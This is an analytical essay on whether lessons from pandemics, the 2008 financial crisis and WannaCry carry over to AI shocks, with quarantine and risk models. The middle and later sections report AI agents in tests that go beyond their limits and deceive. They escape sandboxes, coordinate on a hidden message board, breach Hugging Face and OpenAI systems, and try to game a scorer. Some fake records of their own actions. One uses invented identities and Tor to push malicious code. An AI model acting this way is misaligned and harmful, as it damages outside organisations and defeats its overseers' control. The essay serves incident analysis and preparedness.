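# Where pandemic, financial and cyber crisis analogies fail for AI shocks, and which lessons survive

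## What is borrowed when an AI shock is compared to a past crisis

An AI shock is a sudden, large harm or disruption caused by AI systems, the people using them, or the failure of those systems. Policy writers more often call this an "AI crisis" or an "AI emergency". "Sudden" excludes slow changes, such as the gradual loss of certain jobs, and "large" excludes harm to a single user who follows a chatbot's bad advice.

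Nobody has much practice with AI shocks, so planners start from older crises, mainly the COVID-19 pandemic, the financial crisis of 2007-08 and large cyberattacks. This kind of borrowing predates most planning for AI. In 2010 Scott Charney of Microsoft proposed that internet providers isolate infected computers as health authorities isolate the sick, and Bruce Schneier (2010), in *Internet Quarantines*, noted that the idea was not new even then. *Handling Pandemic-Scale Cyber Threats* (2024) applies six lessons from COVID-19 to cyber events severe enough to force every member of a large group to live or do business differently for a month or more. The Georgetown Security Studies Review has proposed practices from American pandemic-preparedness law as models for AI emergencies. Some of these borrowed ideas are probably sound, but others may depend on a fact about the earlier crisis that doesn't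 hold when AI causes the harm.

The answer also varies with what has gone wrong. Four kinds of AI shock differ enough to need separate treatment:

- Failure of a widely used model or provider. A few companies supply the models on which many banks, hospitals and software firms rely, so one faulty update or outage can stop work in all of them at once.
- AI-assisted attack by people. The attackers intend the harm and AI makes them more capable, whether the weapon is a computer intrusion or a pathogen.
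- Unauthorised action by AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out a chain of steps on its own, with tools such as a web browser or a command line. It may take steps that nobody sanctioned, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the worst version people cannot readily regain control, and Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, treat that as a class of emergency in need of its own response protocols.
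- AI-driven financial panic. Automated trading, or false content that AI produces, sets off a rush to sell assets or withdraw deposits.

One kind of crisis can start another. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, gives the example of a cyberattack that triggers a market panic. The study also looks for lessons in three past crises, which are the source of much of what planners borrow.

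### The three reference crises

The financial crisis of 2007-08 began in the American market for subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit. As the loans went bad, banks failed, credit markets froze and assets lost more than $2 trillion in value. The Federal Reserve, the US Treasury and their European counterparts responded with emergency lending, guarantees and bailouts. For a comparison with AI, the most important point is that these institutions existed before the crisis and could supply the money that had run short. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across borders, was created afterwards.

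WannaCry was ransomware, software that encrypts a computer's files and demands payment for their release. It was also a worm, so it copied itself from machine to machine without anyone opening an attachment. On Friday 12 May 2017 it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. England's National Health Service (NHS) was not the target but was badly affected. The National Audit Office, Britain's public-spending auditor, reported in its *Investigation* (2017) that 34 of the 236 NHS trusts that run hospitals and other services lost access to devices, another 46 reported disruption without infection, and the NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The worm was stopped the same day, largely by accident. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher writing as MalwareTech, explained in *How to Accidentally Stop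 a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) that he noticed the code trying to reach an unregistered web address. He registered it to track infections, as he had done with several thousand other addresses in the past year, and WannaCry shut itself down whenever that address answered. Hutchins warned that the attackers could delete the check and try again. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) records that a new sample with a different address was circulating three days later, and that researchers at Check Point, a security firm, registered that address too.

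COVID-19 is the standard example of improvisation. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency in January 2020 but could not enforce a common policy, and governments chose their own. Sweden relied mainly on voluntary restraint, China imposed mass screening and compulsory quarantine, and New Zealand aimed to eliminate the disease and had early success. The official death toll exceeds 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths (those above the number normally expected) range from 19.2 to 36.3 million. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, vaccines finally brought the global fatality rate down sharply.

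### What Chatham House takes from them

Wilkinson and colleagues ask when a disaster leads to lasting international rules, because they suspect that rapid progress on rules for AI will have to wait for one. They think the response to the 2007-08 financial crisis succeeded because it met four conditions at once. The harm was symmetric, with failing banks and frozen credit in every major economy, so each had a reason to cooperate. Institutions with the necessary capacity already existed. Causation was clear, because regulators understood how trouble passed from bank to bank and could agree on a diagnosis. Authority was concentrated, because emergency powers let a few officials bypass the usual vetoes.

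Britain could coordinate its response to WannaCry because its new National Cyber Security Centre had the technical standing to do so, and the government later centralised its handling of cyber crises. Little followed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction. Governments also failed to cooperate on COVID-19, although its scale and urgency should have led them to. They quarrelled over the origin of the virus, competed for vaccines and left the WHO too weak to lead.

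The four conditions are meant to explain when a crisis leads to lasting rules and institutions, which is how this study defines success. They don't explain how to stop an AI shock. Wilkinson and colleagues count COVID-19 as a failure even though vaccines worked, and they grant that the merits of the 2008 rescue are still disputed, though the scale of the later reforms is not. The man who stopped WannaCry was on a week off and had no authority over anyone, so stopping a shock doesn't always require concentrated authority. Three cases are also few for four conditions, particularly when all four conditions come from one case. The claim of clear causation seems too strong, since banks stopped lending to one another in the autumn of 2008 largely because none could tell which others held the bad loans. The list of conditions is also inconsistent, because when the study describes which future events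 are most likely to produce durable rules, it replaces concentrated authority with respected technical expertise.

Existing institutions are the most useful part of the comparison for planning a response, because they affect both the rescue and the reform. Wilkinson and colleagues infer from them that governments should invest now in AI safety institutes, the state bodies that test advanced models, and in agreements drafted ahead of time. Symmetric harm is a less reliable part of the comparison. A financial panic or an engineered pandemic might strike all the major powers together, but a failure at one American model provider would hurt that company's customers and perhaps help its competitors abroad.

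### The crisis cycle and all-hazards planning

Emergency managers divide their work into phases of preparation, detection, response and recovery, though the boundaries vary by author. RAND's *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (2026), for instance, sorts the field into 45 task areas across preparedness, response and recovery. Detection is worth keeping separate because it can take up much of the first day.

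The NHS's experience with WannaCry covers the whole cycle. During preparation, NHS Digital, the service's technology body, told trusts on 17 March and again on 28 April 2017 to install the Windows patch, but the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether they had. Inspectors had assessed 88 trusts for cyber-security and passed none. On the day of the attack, the first trusts reported trouble in the late morning, and word reached NHS England's emergency team at 1:06 pm. NHS England declared a major incident at 4 pm and decided only at 6:45 pm that it would lead the response. By then, according to MalwareTech, the worm had stopped locking new machines, although the people who had stopped it were still working out what they had done. NHS England ended the major incident a week later. Recovery also meant entering the records that staff had kept on paper while the systems were off.

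All-hazards planning means building one emergency organisation around the tasks that most emergencies share, such as deciding who is in charge, reaching people and protecting the most urgent services, instead of a separate organisation for each threat. The WannaCry attack was a fair test of this approach because the Department had never tested its cyber plan locally and NHS England relied on its general emergency procedures instead. Those procedures put emergency care first, and 20 of the 25 infected acute hospital trusts kept treating urgent patients through the weekend. The procedures helped much less with diagnosis. According to the National Audit Office, NHS England found that it took longer to establish the cause, the scale and who was affected than it would after a major transport accident. Email was down in many places, partly because trusts had switched it off, so staff used telephones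 and WhatsApp.

Governments are now extending the same approach to AI. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Australia intends to use its existing crisis framework. In response, The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) warns against defaulting to cyber arrangements that do not fit.

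### Testing a borrowed lesson

A lesson from a past crisis is a claim that some action produced some result. The action depended on supporting conditions, which are facts without which it would have failed. Testing a borrowed lesson means stating it precisely, identifying its supporting conditions, and checking whether they hold for each kind of AI shock. A difference between the past crisis and an AI shock counts as a disanalogy only if it removes a supporting condition.

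The second step is the hard one because people who write up lessons tend to describe what they did and say less about what allowed it to work. The best evidence comes from comparing places where an action succeeded with places where it failed. Quarantine is a good subject because it has a long record of success and failure.

The lesson is that isolating carriers, and the people they may have infected, stops the spread. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* notes that tracing and quarantine worked against smallpox and against SARS, the respiratory disease that broke out in 2003, but not in Britain's foot-and-mouth epidemic among livestock. COVID-19 proved much harder to control than SARS, and a likely reason is timing. SARS patients showed symptoms before they became infectious, so doctors could find and isolate them in time. People with COVID-19 became infectious first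 and spread the disease while they still felt well. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* offers this difference as a possible explanation. Control can require that very little transmission happens before symptoms. In a modelling study that *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* reviews, each case infected more than 2.5 others on average, and tracing with isolation stopped the outbreak when under 1% of transmission came before symptoms.

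So the first supporting condition is that responders can identify the carriers while isolation still helps. The second is that the harm travels by a limited number of routes which somebody is able to close. Work on computer worms brings out both. In 2003 Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, took the standard model of an infection that spreads by random contact and applied it to Code-Red, a worm that had infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours in July 2001:

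di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Here i is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, and β is the contact rate, the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per unit of time. A worm that picks targets at random from the 2^32 internet addresses has β = rN/2^32, where r is the rate at which it tries addresses and N is the number of vulnerable machines. For Code-Red, about one attempt in 12,000 reaches a vulnerable machine. While i is small, the infected share grows roughly as e^(βt), so delaying quarantine by a time d multiplies the number of infected machines by about e^(βd). The outcome also depends on chance. After four hours, simulated worms had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but no more than 80% in 95 out of 100 outbreaks.

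Moore and colleagues then added defences to the simulation. They found that a system can contain a realistic worm only if it reacts automatically within minutes and blocks nearly all internet paths. They tried blocking traffic by address, which needs a constantly updated list of infected machines. They also tried blocking it by content, which needs only one signature for the worm but assumes that the worm does not change its form as it spreads.

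Quarantine has a price too, and WannaCry puts a rough figure on it. Of the 80 trusts that the attack affected, 46 reported no infection. Some had shut down their own systems as a precaution, or cut themselves off from the NHS network, before any central advice reached them; others depended on an infected neighbour that had gone offline. (Wilkinson and colleagues write that over 34% of trusts found their files encrypted. In the National Audit Office's figures 34% is the share with any disruption at all, and the trusts that lost access to devices come to 14%.)

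Quarantine does not help with an outage at a model provider, one of the four kinds of AI shock. The customers fail together because they share a supplier, not because they infect one another. If the model keeps running but gives wrong answers, both conditions for quarantine hold, because the source is easy to identify and the customer can close the route by disconnecting. Disconnecting also takes the service away, which is bearable only if the customer can work without it.

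Whether an AI agent can be quarantined depends on where it runs. While it runs on its developer's own servers, the developer can in principle list the processes and control every connection to the outside, provided that someone notices the trouble. Quarantine fails if the agent has copied its model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, to rented or stolen machines elsewhere. Nobody then has a list of the processes, and they can connect through any route on the internet.

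Quarantine cannot stop a financial panic, because there are no carriers to isolate. Depositors panic when they see a share price fall, and everyone can see it. An exchange can halt trading for a while, but the fear still spreads in other ways. AI does not cause this problem, since quarantine would have worked no better against the panic of 2008, when central banks lent money instead.

The remaining case is attacks by people, such as computer worms. Whether quarantine works against a worm depends on how fast the worm spreads and whether its code keeps a stable form, as Code-Red's did. Although worms and biological viruses are physically very different, the same equation describes both, and quarantine does not require a living body. But quarantine by hand works only if the outbreak is slow enough for people to keep up, and worms spread too fast for that.

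Designing a pathogen with an AI model's help would not in itself change whether quarantine works, even though it would seem a dramatic departure from 2020. Doctors would still need to know whether patients show symptoms before they infect others, as they did with SARS. An attacker might deliberately choose a pathogen that spreads before symptoms appear, and isolating the visibly ill would then fail for the same reason it struggled against COVID-19. Similarities between pathogens can also mislead planners. Coronaviruses cause both SARS and COVID-19, so a health ministry that had prepared for a second SARS would have had good reason to trust its plan until it learned that COVID-19 can spread before symptoms appear.

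## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents

From 11 to 13 July 2026, about 700 AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI was running the agents in a test of how well its models could attack software. Nobody had told them to access Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI did not learn of the attack until 20 July, a week after it ended. The damage was small enough to make the attack closer to a near miss than to a full AI shock. But few AI incidents have such a detailed public record, so this one is useful for checking claims about how an AI shock would unfold.

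Most of the record comes from two investigations published on 26 August. One is OpenAI's own account, the *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two staff members of METR, which tests advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. It drew on six days at OpenAI's offices, about 1,300 agent transcripts and the agents' messages to one another. OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of it to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

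### Warnings before the attack

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, which are environments meant to be cut off from the internet and from one another. To measure the most its models could do, it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. Some of the tasks were impossible, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model at OpenAI. Those 198 account for 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

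The agents could fetch software packages from an internal store that many of them shared. In May, during training runs, some began leaving notes for one another there, and the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the store to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed both around that time.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' traffic brought the store down. This time responders found that agents had obtained administrator access. They took the store offline, revoked credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and brought a rebuilt store online on 6 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or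 see why communication between agents mattered.

Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Early the next day, agents reached the internet again through a separate flaw that OpenAI did not know about. That afternoon they started a new message board.

### The message board and the attack

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Late on 8 July, one agent started what became the main message board by asking for help with an impossible task. About 1,200 agents found the board, and by the end of 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents, and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

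Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, which would have been enough for full marks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and their written reasoning shows they assumed that the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag. Much of what they did over the next four days, including the attack, was an attempt to get around this check, which OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not have.

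Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and secondarily to steal answers. OpenAI and early press coverage, such as Fortune (2026), put more weight on the search for solutions. The evidence for METR's view includes an AI-generated classification of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour. It labelled about 60% of them as mainly interested in the scorer, and roughly 30% as mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators did not have time to check this carefully, and they found the two motives hard to separate. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical reconstruction, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

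On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data, and hundreds of other agents stopped their other work to join in. That afternoon agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines. In under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several clusters of servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Some agents assigned work to others, and they developed conventions for pausing or vetoing risky steps.

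Many agents wrote in their reasoning that this was outside their assigned task, but nearly all of them went ahead. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that did not take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another continued the attack but refrained from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines.

### Detection, containment and recovery

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that appear to have been the attack's main coordinators. Nobody has explained why, though Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed the runs. It can't have been OpenAI responding to the attack, because OpenAI did not yet know about it. The remaining agents continued until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. Luck therefore helped limit the attack, as it had when Marcus Hutchins registered WannaCry's web address.

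Hugging Face had found the intrusion with help from a language model that sorts its security alerts. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that co-founder Thomas Wolf later described many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy, that did not look like the work of a person. Staff closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced credentials. Hugging Face then published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model powered it or who was running it. Commercial models refused to process the attack data, so the team used its own machines to analyse it with an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

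For the next few days, Hugging Face could shut the agents out but had no way to switch them off. OpenAI could have done that, but it didn't know that they were the attackers. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI discovered the attack because its agents had begun attacking its own systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. A monitoring alert fired at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from OpenAI's systems.

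OpenAI discovered the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, but Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own response (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Neither company had identified the attacker until they compared their findings. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

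Containment inside OpenAI took longer. On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages, and blocked ExploitGym from running. They also began a full rebuild of the compromised cluster. By 23 July staff had reported every workload of the research model's family as shut down, but they had missed another version of the model on OpenAI's own servers, which they later found and shut down on 29 July.

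The attack did fairly little damage to Hugging Face. *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (IBTimes UK) reports that the company found no tampering with public models or datasets, and that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. Working out what had happened took much longer than cutting off the agents' access. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 recovered actions, many of them encrypted. In around 7% of the OpenAI transcripts that METR and Redwood examined, an agent had faked parts of the record of its own actions. All the fakes the investigators found were small trials of the technique, though more skilful ones would have been harder to find.

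### A new kind of hazard, or a containment failure?

People still disagree about what kind of event this was. t3n's *Agentische KI* (November 2026) asks whether it was just sloppiness or a new threat.

The argument that this was a new kind of threat depends on the agents' coordination. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of an automated agent collective attacking without authorisation. Wijk and colleagues found that the group achieved things that one agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time, because some agents were willing to ruin their own chances of passing to help the rest. For instance, an agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it cannot observe what the scorer does next. Agents that were nearly out of budget therefore left scripts that would report to the board after their runs ended, and one of these scripts revealed part of the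 command that started the scorer. A safety plan that considers only one agent in one sandbox would not anticipate this kind of cooperation.

The investigators could not tell how much working together had helped the agents and how much it had distracted them. The agents never found their general method of fooling the scorer during the period the investigators studied. Nobody instructed these agents to set up a message board, but OpenAI found that during training some agents had occasionally used improvised channels to collaborate and that training had reinforced the habit. This finding comes from OpenAI's review of its own training, which was outside METR's remit. In late July, shortly before it agreed that remit with OpenAI, METR had called for independent investigations that would trace such behaviour to particular training runs, as The Decoder reported.

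Security specialists have tended to find the attack less novel. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but its techniques were not. It recommends the familiar defenses of isolating whatever executes code, giving each account as little access as possible and making credentials expire quickly. OpenAI agrees that these fundamentals matter as much as ever, but wants several independent layers of them. The warnings before the attack also support this view. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

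OpenAI itself estimates, with hindsight, that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But an alert helps only if somebody then stops the run, and on 27 June the staff who received one decided to let the run continue.

People sometimes cite another set of incidents as evidence that all this is ordinary carelessness. Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed problems in misconfigured tests that a contractor, Irregular, ran on their models. In Anthropic's case, the models breached three real organisations, as Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026. These incidents fit the carelessness reading well, because the remedy for a misconfigured test is to configure it properly.

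The Hugging Face attack had a different cause. OpenAI ran the test in its own environment, and the agents got out by exploiting flaws in software that was supposed to help contain them. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later described the incidents involving Irregular, and others involving Britain's AI Security Institute, as separate. The Irregular tests are good evidence that AI companies and their contractors make basic containment mistakes, but not that a wrong setting let OpenAI's agents out. OpenAI's mistakes were to let a great many agents share one service, to give them tasks that could not be done, and to keep going after the warnings.

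The containment reading still better explains why the attack happened, since OpenAI would very probably have prevented it by stopping the tests on 27 June and keeping them off until it understood the message board. The reading is less useful for deciding what to do once something has gone wrong. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI's responders roughly followed ordinary practice by removing the intruders' access, closing the flaw and rebuilding the system, but the repair held for only about two days.

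OpenAI has since tightened its security, but the State of California argues that this was not enough. California sued the company on 16 November 2026, alleging that OpenAI had told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly reported 27. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint also describes an agent that left its sandbox during a training run on 20 September, after the new measures were in place, and contacted an outside chatbot. The complaint alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. No court has tested these allegations.

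## Harms that adapt to the response

Much disaster planning depends on the assumption, usually unstated, that defences don't change where the danger is. Planners estimate where it is greatest and put the defences there. The assumption holds for earthquakes, because strengthening a bridge does not make the next earthquake strike a tunnel instead. It did not hold for OpenAI in July 2026, when its responders closed one route to the internet and agents found another within two days.

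Lessons from earthquakes, and perhaps from COVID-19, rely partly on the source of the harm not adapting when people defend against it. If the source of an AI shock does adapt, those lessons are less well supported.

### What happens when the defence changes

An earthquake is a passive hazard, a source of harm that does not adapt to the response. If a city reinforces its schools, the next earthquake is no more likely to hit the hospitals, so the city keeps the whole benefit. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) notes that because nobody can say when or where an earthquake will strike, managers have concentrated on making buildings less vulnerable and recovery quicker. Some AI failures are passive too. For example, the fault in a bad model update does not move to a new weak point when the model's customers switch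 to a backup.

Viruses adapt to the response, because vaccination favours variants that can infect vaccinated people. A vaccine may therefore protect less well in its second year. But mutations arise independently of the vaccine, and a virus cannot anticipate a defence, so a health ministry can publish its plans for next winter without making them less effective.

Strategic adversaries, such as terrorists, ransomware gangs and hostile states, observe or predict a defence and choose their actions accordingly. They can react to a defence that a government has only announced, wait for it to lapse, or decide that an attack is no longer worth the effort.

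Some AI systems work around obstacles to reach a goal. If someone blocks one path, the system looks for another and may use what it has learned about the defence. Such a system fits the definition of a strategic adversary, which doesn't require malice. The agents that attacked Hugging Face even took precautions against a check that did not exist. But a system's goal may be as minor as a test score, and someone else set it. Whoever controls the computers can also end the attack by stopping the program, a power defenders seldom have over terrorists.

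### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Risk analysts often use this formula:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

For a flood, the threat is the probability that the river reaches a certain height in a given year. The vulnerability is the probability that the levee fails at that height, and the consequence is the damage if it does. Multiplying the three to estimate risk goes back at least to nineteenth-century forecasts of flooding on the Thames. The US Department of Homeland Security uses this method in its models of earthquakes, floods and hurricanes, which the National Research Council judged to be near the state of the art. Multiplication works for these hazards because a higher levee lowers the vulnerability without affecting the rain.

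The Department also used the product for terrorism, where the National Research Council found it inadequate. Protecting one target makes another more attractive, so a change in vulnerability changes the threat. An analyst who ignores this will overrate a defence if attackers can switch targets, and underrate it if the defence deters them.

Treating an adversary's choice of target as fixed can greatly underestimate the loss. Suppose a defender can fully protect only one of two sites, A worth 100 and B worth 80. If a storm will strike A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, the defender should protect A and accept an expected loss of 0.1 × 80 = 8. But an adversary who sees that A is protected will strike B, causing a loss of 80. A defender who used the storm's probabilities would have estimated a tenth of that loss, because protecting A raised the probability of a strike on B from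 0.1 to 1.

The defender can do better by choosing at random. If the defender protects A with probability p and B otherwise, the expected loss is 100(1 − p) when the adversary strikes A and 80p when it strikes B. The adversary will take whichever is larger, so the defender sets them equal:

100(1 − p) = 80p, which gives p = 5/9

The expected loss is then about 44 wherever the adversary strikes.

| Policy | Expected loss to the storm | Expected loss to an adversary who knows the policy |
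|---|---|---|
| Always protect A | 8 | 80 |
| Always protect B | 90 | 100 |
| Protect A with probability 5/9, otherwise B | 44 | 44 |

Treating bad weather as an enemy is costly too, since random protection loses 44 to a storm when the defender could have lost 8.

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, solved the general problem for cases in which protection reduces damage linearly. The defender should concentrate on the sites where protection does the most good if the threat is chance, and spread protection to limit the damage at the most vulnerable site if the threat is an adversary. Neither rule matches the common practice of dividing resources proportionally. In the example, 5/9 equals A's share of the total value only because there are two sites. With a third site worth 60, the best probabilities are about 49%, 36% and 15%, while the shares of value are 42%,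 33% and 25%.

Random protection depends on the adversary not seeing the result of the draw. *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* (2017) describes the classic version of the problem, in which the defender assigns guards at random and an intelligent attacker can study the defender's strategy before picking a target. The adversary in the example gains nothing from knowing the odds, but if it knows where the guards are each night, it takes 80 when they are at A and 100 when they are at B, or about 89 on average. The defender would then do better to guard A every night and lose 80. An AI agent with administrator access to the defender's own systems might well be able to see where the guards are. Where protection is divisible, the defender can avoid the problem by putting 5/9 of it at A and the rest at B, since there is then no draw to discover.

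### What the attacker knows and the defender doesn't

An adversary may also know more about its own chances than the defender. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine two attack plans, each of which would kill a million people if it succeeded and there were no defence. Both sides believe that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B 60%. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. An attacker with no further information would choose B, so a defender following a conventional analysis would spend the whole budget on defending against B.

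Now suppose the attacker finds out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses B. Otherwise the attacker uses A. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, and defending against both saves 576,000. The best defence changes because the attacker can do research, even though the defender has learned nothing new about either plan.

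Past data can mislead in the same way. In another of their invented examples, type A attacks have succeeded 46% of the time and type B attacks 11%, so the defender strengthens defences against A. The attackers know, but the defender doesn't, that elite attackers carried out most of the type A attacks and ordinary attackers nearly all the type B ones. Elite attackers succeed 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, and ordinary attackers 5% with A and 10% with B. Each group does better with B, and the new defences push both towards it. An AI developer that builds its monitoring around the routes agents took last month could make this mistake, because the record reflects what those agents knew and tried and may not include an easier route.

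Even a good ranking of dangers can become wrong if the attacker reads it. Brown and Cox describe a defender who ranks five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, avoids the bottom two because they probably won't work, and carries out the third. A different attacker, unsure of success, might instead pick the attack that the defender rates most likely to succeed, which would make the ranking correct.

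As a remedy, *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) recommends working out the attacker's best reply to each possible defence, then choosing the defence for which that reply does the least harm. The 5/9 calculation is a very small example of this method.

Barry Ezell, who had defended the formula with several colleagues, rejected the criticism, replying that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot consider what terrorists know but analysts do not. That seems right, but it is an argument for hedging and does not make the alternative easy to use. In 2010 the National Research Council called the subject controversial and said that game theory could not yet handle problems of realistic complexity. Some experts it cites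 think ordinary probabilities are good enough for analyzing a narrow set of attacks.

There is also some doubt about how strategic human attackers are. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Terrorism Is Not Effective* that most terrorists are impulsive, prepare badly and favour difficult methods such as bombs, and that the typical attack kills almost nobody. Much of a defence designed to withstand a perfect strategist may be unnecessary against such people. The equivalent question for AI agents is how they behave when somebody resists them, and there is now a little evidence on that.

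### AISI's 122 runs

In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, disclosed that some agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the test compared two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to find a target such as protected data. Seven models made 122 runs in total. AISI had switched off the filters against dangerous cyber work, as OpenAI had in its ExploitGym test, but it had also deliberately given the agents internet access.

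In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

Most of the actions were part of a single Mythos 5 agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also used Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions.

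The agent changed its tactics during the attack when it met resistance, much as a human con artist would. The attack still failed. The maintainer refused the code, and the use of Tor set off an alert in AISI's general security monitoring on the morning of 28 July. Staff ended all the runs within an hour.

Another agent's behaviour might matter more to a defender. It left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them, so stopping one agent did not remove what it had learned.

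Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", which fits AISI's explanation that the agents acted this way to complete the task. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt had led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. But these mistakes don't explain everything, because in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

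The one-in-five figure should not be generalised. It comes from one evaluation, with the filters off and the internet open, and AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. AISI also could not establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they took the scenario to be fictional. It was investigating its own test, though it intends to have METR conduct an independent review. It has found no resulting real-world harm. The agents worked around people who stood between them and the answer, but none tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's systems.

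### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

AISI knew whose agents these were as soon as it looked, but a government under attack might not. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the research organisation RAND ran four times, with different participants, over two months from spring 2025. In each session, between 11 and 14 people played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. Each session lasted two hours and had two turns.

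In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the participants learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

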